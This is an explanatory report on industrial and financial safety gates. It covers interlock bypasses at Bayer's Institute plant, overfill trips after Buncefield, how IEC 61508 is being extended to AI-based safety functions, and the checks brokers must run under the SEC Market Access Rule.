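The plant was restarting after a long shutdown, and the operators had little training in using its new control system for this unit. Stocks of methomyl were running low, and many staff had been working 60 to 70 hours a week.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator opened the feed valve by hand, and waste began flowing into a nearly empty vessel. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. The waste was up to 40% methomyl, compared with about 22% in normal operation. Laboratory results from upstream had already shown far too much methomyl, but the staff running the start-up had not looked at them. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the vessel was filling.

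Operators started the circulation pump that evening, when the contents were at 60 to 65 °C. The temperature soon began to rise, and the operator at the controls thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was shut and the waste was already reacting. At about 10:25 p.m. a high-pressure alarm sounded. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a common problem on the old vessel, and asked two colleagues to check it. The vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m. as they approached. One died at the scene and the other 41 days later.

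Eight other people needed treatment for possible chemical exposure, and officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors for over three hours. A tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, stood about 70 feet from the vessel. The vessel flew in another direction and the tank survived. The investigators concluded that if the vessel had hit the top of the tank's protective frame, the impact might have released methyl isocyanate.

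The team that carried out Bayer's hazard analysis in 2005 did not know about the bypasses that disabled the interlocks. It assumed that the interlocks would be working and that operators would follow the procedure, so it saw no need for more protection against a runaway reaction.

After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had already recommended that the site revise its procedures for bypassing interlocks, including temporary bypasses during start-up.

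### How often safety functions are out of action

Official investigations give precise figures for single sites, but they cover sites where something went wrong. At Buncefield, staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the tank stayed in use until the new one arrived in July. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, ran without a working high-level switch for at least nine months. A trip with a PFD of 0.005 is out of action for an average of about two days a year, so nine months equals roughly 150 years of its expected downtime.

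In *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007), the independent Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, which supervised the investigation, cites data from a US operator showing one overfill in every 3,300 filling operations. At that rate, a tank filled twice a week would overflow about once in 32 years, and a depot with twenty such tanks would have an overflow about every 19 months.

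This figure does not show how often trips fail, because it does not include how many fillings reached the trip level or how many tanks had a trip. Assuming every tank had one, the failure rate would be about 3% if one filling in 100 reached the trip level, and about 30% if one in 1,000 did.

Test records include only the faults that a test can find. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board points out that staff can fully test a switch on a tank roof only by raising the liquid to it, which is risky and which they are often reluctant to do. The lever test on Tank 912 would have recorded a working switch every time. Bypasses are even harder to count if nobody logs them, which may be why the German figure for machine guards is only an estimate.

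The investigation board asked the industry to develop systems that control and log overrides. It also wanted depots to record fuel movements and the operation of their overfill protection, and to keep those records for at least a year in a form that outsiders could read. The records would let a regulator find a disabled trip before an accident.

### What changed at fuel depots

The investigation board wanted industry and regulators to agree on one method, based on IEC 61511, for deciding the SIL of overfill protection. The method had to account for nearby populations, how busy the depot was, how closely operators watched the filling, and "realistic reliability expectations" for gauges. A company with a gauge like the one on Tank 912 could then no longer justify a weak trip by assuming the gauge was reliable.

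The board also recommended automatic overfill protection, physically and electrically separate from the gauge, for petrol and other highly flammable liquids. This went beyond IEC 61511, which allows a person to be part of the protection, and beyond the first proposals of a joint task group of regulators and industry, which had not required automatic systems. The board argued that if an operator must both watch the gauge and answer the final alarm, a single distraction can defeat both safeguards.

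These recommendations covered at least the large petrol depots, which the task group had defined by features such as tank walls over five metres high and filling rates above 100 cubic metres an hour. The investigation board expected regulators to treat its recommendations as the minimum for complying with existing law, and did not ask for a new law. The COMAH Competent Authority said that by 2011 regulators, companies and unions had agreed on higher standards for all British sites storing large volumes of petrol. Companies were to upgrade their sites to meet these standards, and the regulators were monitoring progress.

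### Whether the trip gained new grounds

The main recommendation left the trip's function largely unchanged. The trip would still respond to a high level in the tank by stopping the filling. Tank 912 at Buncefield already had a switch that was supposed to do this automatically and independently of the gauge, so the recommendation was for other depots to install the same protection and for all depots to make sure it worked. More tanks would have trips, and each trip would have to be more reliable.

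The board allowed trips to act in different ways. Suddenly closing a valve can cause trouble upstream when the fuel comes from a ship, a train or a refinery, so the trip might divert the flow or stop a pump instead. Engineers would still choose the action in advance. The board also wanted the receiving depot to be able to stop a delivery without relying on anyone at the other end of the pipeline. This would give the depot's staff a power they had lacked at Buncefield, without giving the trip any discretion.

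The board asked depots to consider gas detectors in the walled areas around their tanks, and suggested that a high vapour reading should trigger action, for example through the overfill protection system. This could have given trips a new ground for acting. A trip could then respond to a leaking pipe, which a level switch cannot detect, but it would also have a new source of false trips. The new ground would still be a measurement with a set limit, and under IEC 61511 it would have to go through hazard analysis first. The COMAH Competent Authority does not mention this extension in its summary of the standards agreed by 2011, so Buncefield is stronger evidence that investigators proposed a new ground than that trips gained one.

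After the Institute accident, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board told Bayer to examine in its hazard analyses the risk that people would deliberately bypass safeguards. It also recommended that the local health department set up a programme with the right to enter chemical plants, audit them and require changes to their safety plans. Both recommendations were aimed at the people who run and oversee the interlocks, and the Board did not ask for interlocks with wider powers. Bayer never rebuilt the methomyl unit, so both the process and its three interlocks disappeared.

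## How IEC 61508 spread to new industries, to security and to AI

The interlocks at Institute are gone, but since 1998 committees have adapted IEC 61508, which covers such devices, for one industry after another. They are now deciding how it should apply to AI.

### Editions and industry versions

According to IEC (2010), the second edition of the standard's software part replaced the 1998 first edition. The table gives dates for the general standard and four of the versions that followed it.

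| Field | Standard | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any industry | IEC 61508 | 1998 to 2000 | 2010 |
| Railway software | IEC 62279 | 2002 | 2015 |
| Process plants | IEC 61511 | 2003 | 2016 |
| Machinery | IEC 62061 | 2005 | 2021 |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | 2011 | 2018 |

Some versions stay closer to IEC 61508 than others. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the current text of IEC 62061, places the machinery rules within the framework of IEC 61508. A different body, ISO, wrote the car standard, ISO 26262, and replaced the four SILs with its own levels, A to D, but *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the standard as a derivative of IEC 61508.

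Ideas from standards based on IEC 61508 also make their way back into it. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a post by a technology consultancy, lists several topics in the coming third edition that ISO 26262, the standard for cars, already covers, such as memory errors that flip a single bit. It also reports that makers of mobile machinery struggle to find complex sensors, such as 3D laser scanners, that comply with IEC 61508. The third edition begins to address how they could use parts developed for cars.

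### Who spread the standard

In the 2025 draft, IEC says a major aim of IEC 61508 is to help committees write standards for their own products and industries. Companies use IEC 61508 directly where no such standard exists.

IEC classes IEC 61508 as a "basic safety publication". IEC expects its technical committees to use such publications wherever they apply, but the requirements cover a product only if the committee responsible for that product refers to them or includes them. Each industry's committee therefore decides how much of IEC 61508 to adopt. IEC marked the draft of Part 1 as of interest to 21 committees, including those for railways, machinery and medical equipment.

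IEC standards are voluntary, but regulators gave them force. HSE expects hazardous sites in Britain to justify any departure from the relevant standards, and the Buncefield investigators wanted a common method based on IEC 61511. Companies use IEC 61508 widely even though, as Gofore points out, it is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard can.

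IEC 61508 also spread for commercial reasons. Testing organisations such as Germany's TÜVs assess components against the standard, and a manufacturer can then sell the same component in several industries. A company that needs a SIL 2 trip has reason to prefer a sensor that has already been assessed, because it then has less to prove. Some of the people who write the standard also have a stake in its use. The 61508 Association nominates members to the British committee that contributes to the standard, and works on schemes for assessing compliance.

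IEC states in the draft that applying the standard to part of a safety function does not give that part a final SIL, so a buyer cannot rely on a component's certificate alone. For example, certifying the switch on Tank 912 would not have removed the need for its padlock.

### More gates rather than wider ones

The spread of IEC 61508 mostly added separate gates. A factory that follows IEC 62061, the machinery standard, might fit a switch that stops a press when someone opens the guard. That switch has its own owner, limit and hazard, and it has no effect on a petrol tank elsewhere. IEC 62061 covers only risks that arise directly from a machine or from a group of machines working together. Its 2021 edition extended the rules to non-electrical technologies, so a hydraulic valve that stops the press may have to meet more requirements, but the conditions for stopping the press are the same.

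IEC 61511 has grown into a large rulebook in the same way. The complete set that IEC issued in June 2026 runs to 1,411 pages in English and French, but the level switch on a tank still has a narrow function.

Cars fit this pattern less well. A system that brakes for pedestrians has to interpret camera images, and suddenly stopping a car on a motorway is not always safe. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how three documents divide the work:

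- ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems.
- ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even though nothing has broken, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian.
- ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI.

An automatic braking system has a wider remit than a level switch because its designers gave it a broader task, not because a safety standard applies to it. The spread of IEC 61508 therefore left the older gates narrow while bringing some much broader functions under related rules. This conclusion is based on what the standards cover, and individual companies may still have given a single controller more and more tasks.

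### What the standard leaves out

The draft third edition has a long scope clause. Among other things, IEC leaves out:

- hazards from the safety equipment itself, such as electric shock;
- cases where one system can make the risk tolerable and needs to perform less well than SIL 1;
- the choice of SIL for a particular industry's hazards;
- detailed requirements on human factors, although a person can be part of a safety system;
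- the precautions needed to stop unauthorised people from interfering with the system.

The bypassed interlocks at Institute show that excluding human factors matters in practice. The third edition is clearer about the role of human factors, but IEC limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to outside guidance for the rest.

The standard's lower limit, SIL 1, could matter for AI because a developer might avoid the standard by claiming only a small safety benefit for a model. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Kindermann (2025) mentions the view that such uses should not face strong regulation. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, would still ask developers to manage requirements, control versions and provide solid proof that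 the idea works.

### Deliberate attack

Reliability calculations assume that failures happen by chance, but an attacker can choose when the trip fails and create the hazard at the same moment. In the earlier example of two level switches, the company assumed that 10% of failures would affect both at once. An attacker who takes over the controller that reads both switches disables both every time, so the second switch adds no protection.

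In 2017, malware reached the safety controllers of a plant in Saudi Arabia, which showed that attackers could get at the equipment meant to protect a plant when everything else fails.

IEC had started to respond to this kind of threat before the Saudi attack. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires companies to assess security risks. In 2021 IEC amended the machinery standard to refer to security requirements, but left the specific measures to a separate report, IEC TR 63074.

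The third edition of IEC 61508 follows the same approach. A company must consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in its hazard analysis. IEC refers companies mainly to the IEC 62443 series on industrial systems for security requirements and guidance, and to IEC TR 63069 for coordinating safety with security. If an assessment finds a foreseeable attack, the 2025 draft also calls for protective measures throughout the life cycle, but does not specify them.

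Security therefore gained its own standard, IEC 62443, and its own specialists, and the level switch did not have to detect intruders. The drawback is that companies have to make two sets of rules fit together. IEC 62443 has its own security levels, which are different from SILs. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* treats matching the two as an unsolved problem for machines that rely on remote computers for control.

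### The third edition in December 2026

IEC has almost finished the third edition of IEC 61508. It registered the final text of Part 3, which covers software, for formal approval on 1 June 2026. By 13 November, voting had closed on Parts 1 and 3, and the committee's secretariat had returned the proofs. IEC already labels Part 3 "IEC 61508-3:2026" but still lists it as in development.

The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027, and Gofore also thinks 2027 is likely. The Association's timetable is partly out of date, because it places the draft for voting in early 2026, a year after IEC circulated it. Publication in late December 2026 is therefore possible. Companies still work to the second edition until the third is published.

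The software part of the second edition rates design techniques for each SIL. It rates AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. An engineer can still use a technique rated "not recommended", but has to justify the choice. The entry concerns software that reacts flexibly to faults as they occur, and IEC wrote it before today's machine learning, so it gives little help to someone who wants a trained model to recognise a hazard.

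The draft third edition of IEC 61508 sorts software into three technology classes, following a scheme in the 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces that report unchanged. The table combines the report's definitions with the scope of the draft third edition.

| Class | Definition | Treatment in the draft third edition |
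|---|---|---|
| I | Developers can build and review the software under existing safety standards | The ordinary requirements apply |
| II | Existing standards cover it only in part, but other methods can fill the gap | The ordinary requirements apply together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | No known methods reduce the risk enough | The draft covers only the hardware that runs it |

A single program can contain software from more than one class. In a neural network, for example, the code libraries may be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

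The classes depend on what engineers know how to check, so software can change class without being modified. If researchers find an adequate way to check a class III model, it becomes class II. ISO and IEC could then allow it in safety functions by revising TS 22440, without changing the scope of IEC 61508. A committee would decide this openly, but a reader who followed only IEC 61508 could miss it.

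### The unfinished specification for class II

TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is still a draft. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. Part 1 will contain the requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice from DIN. Part 3 contains worked examples, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

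If IEC publishes the third edition first, developers of class II software will have to meet requirements that are still unpublished. *TR 5469* can help in the meantime, and *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, describes it as interim guidance. As a technical report, though, *TR 5469* offers advice and sets no requirements.

Manufacturers have their own reasons to want clear rules. Kindermann expects that if a company's AI-based safety device were involved in an accident today, the company would have to explain why it risked using AI. One day a company might instead have to explain why it had not used AI that could have prevented the accident. Kindermann notes that some people think this change will never happen, while others think it already has for simpler applications.

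### AI inside the safety function

The petrol company could replace its level switch with a camera and a trained AI model that detects when the tank is about to overflow. The model would then be part of the safety function, and the trip would fail if the model misclassified the image.

Alternatively, the company could let AI schedule deliveries and open the filling valves, while an ordinary switch still closed the valve at 9.5 metres. The AI would then be part of the equipment that the trip protects. A poor schedule might cause the petrol to reach the switch more often, but the switch could stop the filling without any information about the schedule.

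TR 5469 covers both arrangements, as well as the use of AI to design safety functions. It divides them into six usage levels:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | It is in the safety system and can make automatic decisions about the system's function |
| A2 | It is in the safety system but cannot make such decisions, as with some diagnostic tools |
| B1 | Developers use it only to build the safety system, and the resulting function can make automatic decisions |
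| B2 | Developers use it only to build the safety system, and the resulting function cannot make automatic decisions |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | It is outside the safety function, and separation keeps it from having any effect |

ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods for class III software at any level except D. At every level except D, a model must also stop learning when development ends, because further learning would move it away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

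Putting AI inside the safety function also weakens the written specification, which is the main control on an interlock's remit. A trained model gets its behaviour from examples, and TR 5469 lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the problems of checking such models. The company can specify that the camera system must close the valve before an overflow, but it is harder to specify which features of an image should trigger this, and the model might learn to respond to a shadow that happened to appear in the training pictures.

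Ordinary software checks are less useful for neural networks. Code coverage, a common measure, is how much of a program the tests have run. A neural network typically runs the same code for every image, so a single test could cover nearly all of it and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how engineers can verify machine learning in safety-critical systems.

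### How much testing would be enough

Statistical testing is one possible answer, though Gofore asks how much of it would be sufficient. The basic arithmetic is simple. If a trip fails with probability p each time the plant needs it, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence that the true probability is no higher than p, this figure must be 5% or less, which requires about 3/p tests without a failure. Showing that the tank's alarm meets its target PFD of 0.005 would take about 600 tests without a failure. Showing that it meets the stricter target of 0.0005, which applies if the alarm shares the faulty gauge, would take about 6,000.

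The tests are hard to choose because the calculation works only if they resemble the situations in which the plant will need the trip. The camera system might pass 600 tests in good light and then fail in fog, or when petrol vapour blurs the image. Real demands are too rare to supply the examples, so engineers would have to stage or simulate them and might leave out the conditions that matter. If the company later retrained the model, the old results would not prove that the new version met the target.

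TR 5469 also describes ways of limiting what a model can do when its reliability is in doubt. A conventional backup can take over when monitoring detects a problem, or a supervisory function can hold the system within fixed limits. Developers can also compare the outputs of several models, although models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, much as identical switches can share a fault.

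### Keeping AI outside the trip

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) takes the more cautious approach of keeping a conventional emergency shutdown separate from the AI. The system is for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, one model estimates how fast it is escaping and another forecasts where it will spread, with a range of uncertainty for the operators. The emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps when the hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration at which it can burn, about 4% in air.

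The models performed fairly well on an open dataset. Their concentration forecasts were off by about 0.018 on average, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. But the data came from releases in an open-ended channel, because Flehmig and colleagues knew of no open dataset for the compartment around a ship's tank.

They place the AI at level D because conventional logic controls the shutdown and a mistake by the AI cannot prevent it. But the forecasts and the shutdown use the same sensors, so the forecasts should not count as an independent layer of protection.

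The level D label is also open to dispute, because TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. The forecasts are meant to lower that demand by letting operators act before the plant needs an emergency shutdown. A wrongly reassuring forecast could raise it, if operators waited for the forecast to change as the supervisors at Buncefield waited for their alarms. Moving the forecasts to level C would not change the shutdown's job, but the developers would face stricter conditions on the AI. The models could not go on learning in use, and if they belonged to class III, there would be no accepted way to justify using them.

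## The SEC Market Access Rule: what brokers must block

In the hydrogen system, the conventional shutdown works the same way whatever the AI models forecast. In US share trading, the SEC similarly requires brokers to check every order they send to an exchange, whether a person typed it or a computer program generated it. The SEC adopted this requirement on 3 November 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. Until then, some customers could send orders to an exchange under a broker's name without anyone checking them first.

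### How customers reach an exchange

US stock exchanges admit only registered brokers and dealers as members. Each member has an identifier that shows the exchange whose order it is receiving. A broker has "market access" if it can trade as a member of an exchange or as a subscriber to an alternative trading system (ATS), a venue that matches buyers and sellers but isn't an exchange. A customer such as a hedge fund can't join an exchange, but a broker can let it trade under the broker's identifier. The SEC (2010) distinguished several such arrangements in the release that adopted the rule.

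| Arrangement | Path of the order | Checks before it reaches the market |
|---|---|---|
| Direct market access | Through the broker's systems | The broker can apply its own |
| Sponsored access with filters | Straight to the market, sometimes through a technology company | Filters outside the broker's trading system |
| Naked access | Straight to the market | None |

The broker is legally responsible for the order in all three cases.

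Customers wanted naked access mainly for speed. In January 2010 the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said it gave them, and high-frequency traders in particular, an advantage of a fraction of a second. Sponsored access in general could also lower fees, because exchanges gave volume discounts and a broker could pool several customers' orders under one identifier.

The consultancy Aite Group estimated that naked access accounted for 38% of average daily volume in US shares. Lime Brokerage, in a letter supporting regulation, put the figure at 10% to 38%. The true figure is uncertain, but even 10% would mean that a tenth of the volume traded with no check on the orders.

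### Why the SEC acted

The SEC's proposal, published in the Federal Register in January 2010, describes several expensive mistakes. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen each. Exchange rules did not allow Mizuho to cancel the trade. In September 2008 a large number of erroneous orders from one firm briefly drove Google's share price down by 93%, and Nasdaq had to cancel many trades.

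In 2009 Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after another broker, trading through it, far exceeded its credit limit. The exchange sent Southwest alerts during the day, but these, like the alarms at Buncefield, relied on someone to act on them. Southwest did not respond in time, and the trading continued until the close.

The SEC was also worried about errors that could be much larger. In its own example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes:

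1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

In May 2010, while the SEC was considering comments on its proposal, US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. The SEC cited this "flash crash" to show how fast prices could move, but did not blame it on naked access.

Existing rules left gaps. Guidance from the New York Stock Exchange and from FINRA's predecessor was mostly advisory. Nasdaq had a new compulsory rule, but it covered only Nasdaq and had not yet taken effect. Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, and the SEC thought competition might force them to offer it. A broker that added checks on its own would slow its customers' orders and could lose those customers to a rival. A rule that applied to every broker removed that disadvantage.

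### One order through the checks

Suppose a hedge fund wants to buy 2,000 shares at $2 each, an order worth $4,000. The SEC does not set the sequence of the checks, so the one below is an illustration.

The broker's system confirms that the order comes from a person or account the broker has approved. It then runs a credit check, which counts the $4,000 towards the fund's limit. When a broker trades for itself, a capital limit replaces the credit limit. The SEC also expects brokers to set separate limits for particular industries or securities "where appropriate". Deutsche Bank objected that this was vague and that the SEC might punish a broker for setting too few. The SEC kept the wording and left the choice to the broker's judgement.

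The next check covers price and size. Someone at the fund might swap the two numbers and enter 2 shares at $2,000 instead of 2,000 shares at $2, a mistake the SEC uses as an example. The order would still be worth $4,000, so it would pass the credit check. A price check would block it, because $2,000 is far from the market price. A credit limit alone would also have missed Mizuho's order, the best-known error in the SEC's proposal, because one share at 610,000 yen and 610,000 shares at one yen come to the same amount.

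The broker must also look for duplicates, in case the fund's software is stuck and keeps sending the same order. Duplicates are harder to judge, because a fast trader may send many similar orders on purpose. SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, warned that brokers might refuse orders that were not duplicates. The SEC lets brokers consider the customer's type and trading history, so they can allow more repeated orders from a high-frequency trader than from an individual investor.

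The system then checks whether the fund may trade this security at all. The broker must be permitted to trade it too, so a broker that is not qualified to trade options must block options orders from itself and its customers.

Finally, the order has to satisfy any rules that apply before it is entered. The exchange might have halted trading in the shares, for example. If the fund were selling short (selling shares it does not own), someone would normally have to locate shares to borrow first, and the order would have to carry the right label. Exchanges also have rules for special order types and for unusually small orders.

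If the order fails any of these checks, the system must refuse it. In 2014 SEC staff said that a broker may not send out a failing order and immediately try to cancel it, because the order could trade before the cancellation arrives. They said a broker also may not scramble the order so that the exchange can't process it. The staff confirmed that the checks apply to every price quoted by market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell.

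If the order passes and trades, the broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately, but they may look for fraud and manipulation later. This division helps keep the pre-trade checks narrow. A computer can do most of them using the order and a few stored figures. Deciding whether someone is trying to manipulate a price usually requires a longer trading record and some idea of the trader's intentions.

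### Counting orders instead of trades

The SEC decided that brokers should count orders towards a customer's limit as they enter the market, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before the broker learns which orders have traded. Goldman Sachs had suggested counting only completed trades. The faulty program in the SEC's example sends $6 million of orders a second. If the customer had a $10 million limit, counting orders would stop the program in less than two seconds.

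Counting every order in full can also cause false refusals. Some strategies involve placing many orders and cancelling nearly all of them. If a firm has $5 million of orders open and about 4% of them usually trade, its likely exposure is $200,000, but a full count would put it at $5 million.

The SEC therefore lets a broker discount open orders for the chance that they will not trade. The broker must support the discount with a reasonable risk model and keep checking the model against actual results.

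A large discount makes the gate much weaker against a runaway program. If the broker counted each order at 4% of its value, a customer with a $10 million limit could have $250 million of orders open. The faulty program would run for about 42 seconds before reaching the limit. If all the orders then traded, the exposure would be 25 times what the broker had meant to allow.

The 4% figure comes from normal trading, but a software fault or a sudden fall in prices could make many orders execute at the same time. Relying on the figure in those conditions is similar to the mistake engineers make when they treat two switches as independent and overlook what could disable both. The other checks give some protection because the rule requires brokers to look for erroneous orders both individually and over short periods.

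The discount also makes the credit check depend on a statistical model, and someone has to decide whether that model is still accurate. Without the discount, the check only has to add and compare.

### One limit across five markets

A broker may give a customer access to several markets, each with its own checking system. In the SEC's example, a customer has a total limit of $1 million and access to five markets. The broker can set a limit of $200,000 at each market, so the five systems do not need to communicate.

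The broker may not move unused credit from one market to another, because each system must treat the customer's full amount on every other market as already spent. If a customer with no open orders tries to buy $250,000 of shares on one market, the system there will reject the order, even though it is only a quarter of the total limit. A central running total would avoid this false rejection, but checking every order against it would take time.

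Only securities orders sent to an exchange or an ATS count against the limit. SEC staff expect the broker to consider the customer's other trading, including futures, when setting it. Once the limit is set, a customer could lose heavily on futures during the day and still have its full limit available for shares.

The staff also let a broker raise a limit after the check has started blocking orders, provided the broker follows its procedures and records the reason. Unlike the bypass at Institute, a higher limit still blocks orders above the new figure.

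### The dispute over scope

The SEC received 47 comment letters on its proposal. Nearly all supported the aim, but several objected to the rule's scope. It applied to every way of reaching the market, including a broker's ordinary customer business and trading for its own account. The Securities Traders Association of New York said this would produce duplicative, unnecessary and costly regulation. The Chicago Board Options Exchange accepted that naked access was risky but questioned the need to cover anything else.

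Other commenters, including the Managed Funds Association (which represents hedge funds), argued that the rule should not favour a broker's own trading over its customers'. If only customers' orders had to pass through checks, the broker's own orders would reach the market faster.

The SEC kept the broad scope because typing errors and faulty programs can occur on any route. The Mizuho case supports this view, since a trader inside the firm made the mistake and it had nothing to do with naked access. The SEC also expected that many brokers already had most of the necessary controls. It estimated an average initial technology cost of about $51,000 per broker, while three commenters' estimates ranged from $500,000 to more than $2 million. The SEC replied that its average was low because most brokers would need only small changes.

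Another argument was over the requirement that a broker's controls be reasonably designed to ensure compliance with "all regulatory requirements" that apply in connection with market access. SIFMA wanted the SEC to say that brokers would not be liable for breaches of rules only loosely connected to market access, such as margin requirements, or for offences that depend on a customer's intent.

The SEC answered that the phrase meant existing requirements, which it did not intend to "substantively expand upon", though their content would "adjust over time as laws, rules and regulations are modified". Under the SEC's test, a broker must check an order against a requirement before the order enters the market if that is the only effective way to comply.

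In 2010, SEC Rule 15c3-5 did not make any new kind of order unlawful. But if an exchange later bans a type of order, brokers' systems have to start refusing it, and the SEC does not need to amend the rule. In a chemical plant, the company would have to go back to its hazard analysis to add a new reason to trip. In trading, the decision to change the gate's remit belongs to whoever writes the new requirement, which could be Congress, the SEC, an exchange or FINRA.

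People outside the gate decide on such growth openly, so it is not function creep in Koops's sense. But a reader cannot tell from the text of Rule 15c3-5 alone how many grounds for refusal a broker's system now has.

The commenters who feared new duties were partly right. The trading rules stayed the same, but the SEC can now penalise a broker for having poor controls even if no unlawful order gets through.

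The rule also does not stop a cautious broker from refusing far more orders than the SEC requires. The SEC described its list of financial checks as a baseline and said that brokers might add others. The main restraint is probably commercial, because a broker that keeps refusing good orders can lose customers to other brokers.

### What the SEC widened and narrowed

The proposed rule covered brokers that subscribed to an ATS, but an ATS, unlike an exchange, can also accept subscribers that aren't brokers, such as investment funds. A fund that subscribed directly could therefore have sent orders without passing through any broker's checks.

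None of the nine commenters who addressed this gap wanted to leave it open, but they disagreed about who should close it. Nasdaq suggested applying the rule to subscribers, and the trading firm GETCO suggested requiring all subscribers to become brokers. The SEC made the broker that operates the ATS responsible, as six commenters had recommended. This extended the rule to about 80 operators and raised the SEC's estimate of the number of affected firms from 1,295 to 1,375.

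The SEC narrowed the rule for routing brokers. When another market displays a better price, an exchange often uses a broker to send the order there, to comply with a rule against trading at prices worse than those displayed elsewhere. Eight commenters objected to putting these brokers under the full rule. They argued that the order would already have passed one set of checks, and that the routing broker might not know enough about the customer to repeat them.

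The SEC exempted such routing from most of the rule. Routing brokers must still check for wrong prices, wrong sizes and duplicate orders, because errors can enter an order after the first broker has checked it. The exemption covers only routing for that purpose, so all the checks apply if the broker makes new decisions about where to send an order or offers other routing services.

With both changes, the SEC tried to ensure that every order went through one full set of checks. The broader rule covered orders that would otherwise have had none, and the exemption removed a second set that added little.

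### Who controls the checks

The rule requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. The broker's staff must be able to monitor them in real time, and only the broker may decide to adjust them. The SEC wanted to end arrangements in which a broker accepted a customer's assurance that it had its own controls. In the SEC's view, such customers were in effect policing themselves.

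The broker can buy the software from an exchange or a technology company instead of writing it, provided that the supplier is independent of the customer. The broker must investigate the product and the supplier, and may not simply take the supplier's word. An outside company can maintain the system, and can change a setting if the broker gives a specific instruction each time.

Some customers had good risk systems of their own, and the Managed Funds Association argued that brokers should be able to use them, partly because a slow system supplied by the broker might put customers at a disadvantage to the broker's own traders. The SEC refused to allow this. Customers may run stricter checks, but the broker can't count them towards its duties under the rule.

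The one exception applies when a broker's customer is another broker, which may be the only firm that knows the person placing the order. The broker with market access can then let the other broker handle specific regulatory checks, such as whether that person may trade a certain security. It needs a written contract and must keep reviewing how well the other broker performs. It may not hand over the credit, price and size checks, and it remains responsible for all the checks.

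IEC 61511 leaves open who is responsible for a gate, but the SEC holds the broker whose identifier is on the order responsible. The Commission called brokers "gatekeepers to the financial markets" in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its order in the first enforcement case under the rule. Knight had an account limit that could not stop orders. The gatekeeper in this sense is the company, and the software is a tool the company is responsible for.

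Exclusive control gives less protection when a broker trades for itself and sets its own limit. The rule then relies on the firm's own supervision and regulatory inspections.

### The annual review and certification

A broker must review its controls regularly, and at least once a year it must examine its market access business to check that the controls are still effective. The limits and checks may need to change because the firm has new customers, trades faster or has discovered a weakness. The broker must follow a written procedure for the annual review and keep a record of it.

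The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Some commenters wanted a chief risk officer, a compliance officer or an outside firm to certify instead. Lek Securities argued that chief executives were unlikely to understand computerised controls and would have to hire consultants. The SEC expected specialists to do most of the work and estimated that certification would take the chief executive about five hours a year.

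The certificate is more useful for making a senior person responsible than for testing the trading system, since nobody could do that properly in five hours. It gives the chief executive a reason to question the specialists before signing. At Buncefield, the operations manager did not know how often the tank gauge failed. An annual signature would not guarantee that a manager knew this, but it would make not knowing harder to defend.

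Most of the rule applied from 14 July 2011, and the SEC gave brokers until 30 November 2011 to meet the remaining requirements. FINRA has since regularly published findings on where firms fall short.

### Speed and simple checks

The SEC accepted that the rule's checks would slow orders down. It also thought that trading volume might fall and that some small firms' strategies might stop working. Several commenters feared that markets would become less liquid, making it harder for investors to trade without moving the price.

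Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, studied the last stage of the rule, which took effect in November 2011. They found that the checks added delay and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. But liquidity improved, because firms that post standing offers to buy and sell had more time to update their prices when news arrived, so they lost less to faster traders. Because of competition, the whole benefit went to other investors as lower trading costs. The study does not show how many erroneous orders the checks stopped.

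Brokers and their suppliers still tried to make the delay as short as possible. By 2012 they were moving the checks from ordinary software to field-programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers can configure for one task. According to Markets Media's *Why the SEC’s Market Access Rule is the Critical Test for Compliance* (2012), these chips could apply the checks in nanoseconds.

*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, cites a record of 13.9 nanoseconds between the arrival of the last piece of market data needed for a decision and the start of the resulting order. This figure covers the whole trading process and does not measure a risk check, but a check that added just 100 nanoseconds would make the process about eight times as long for the fastest traders.

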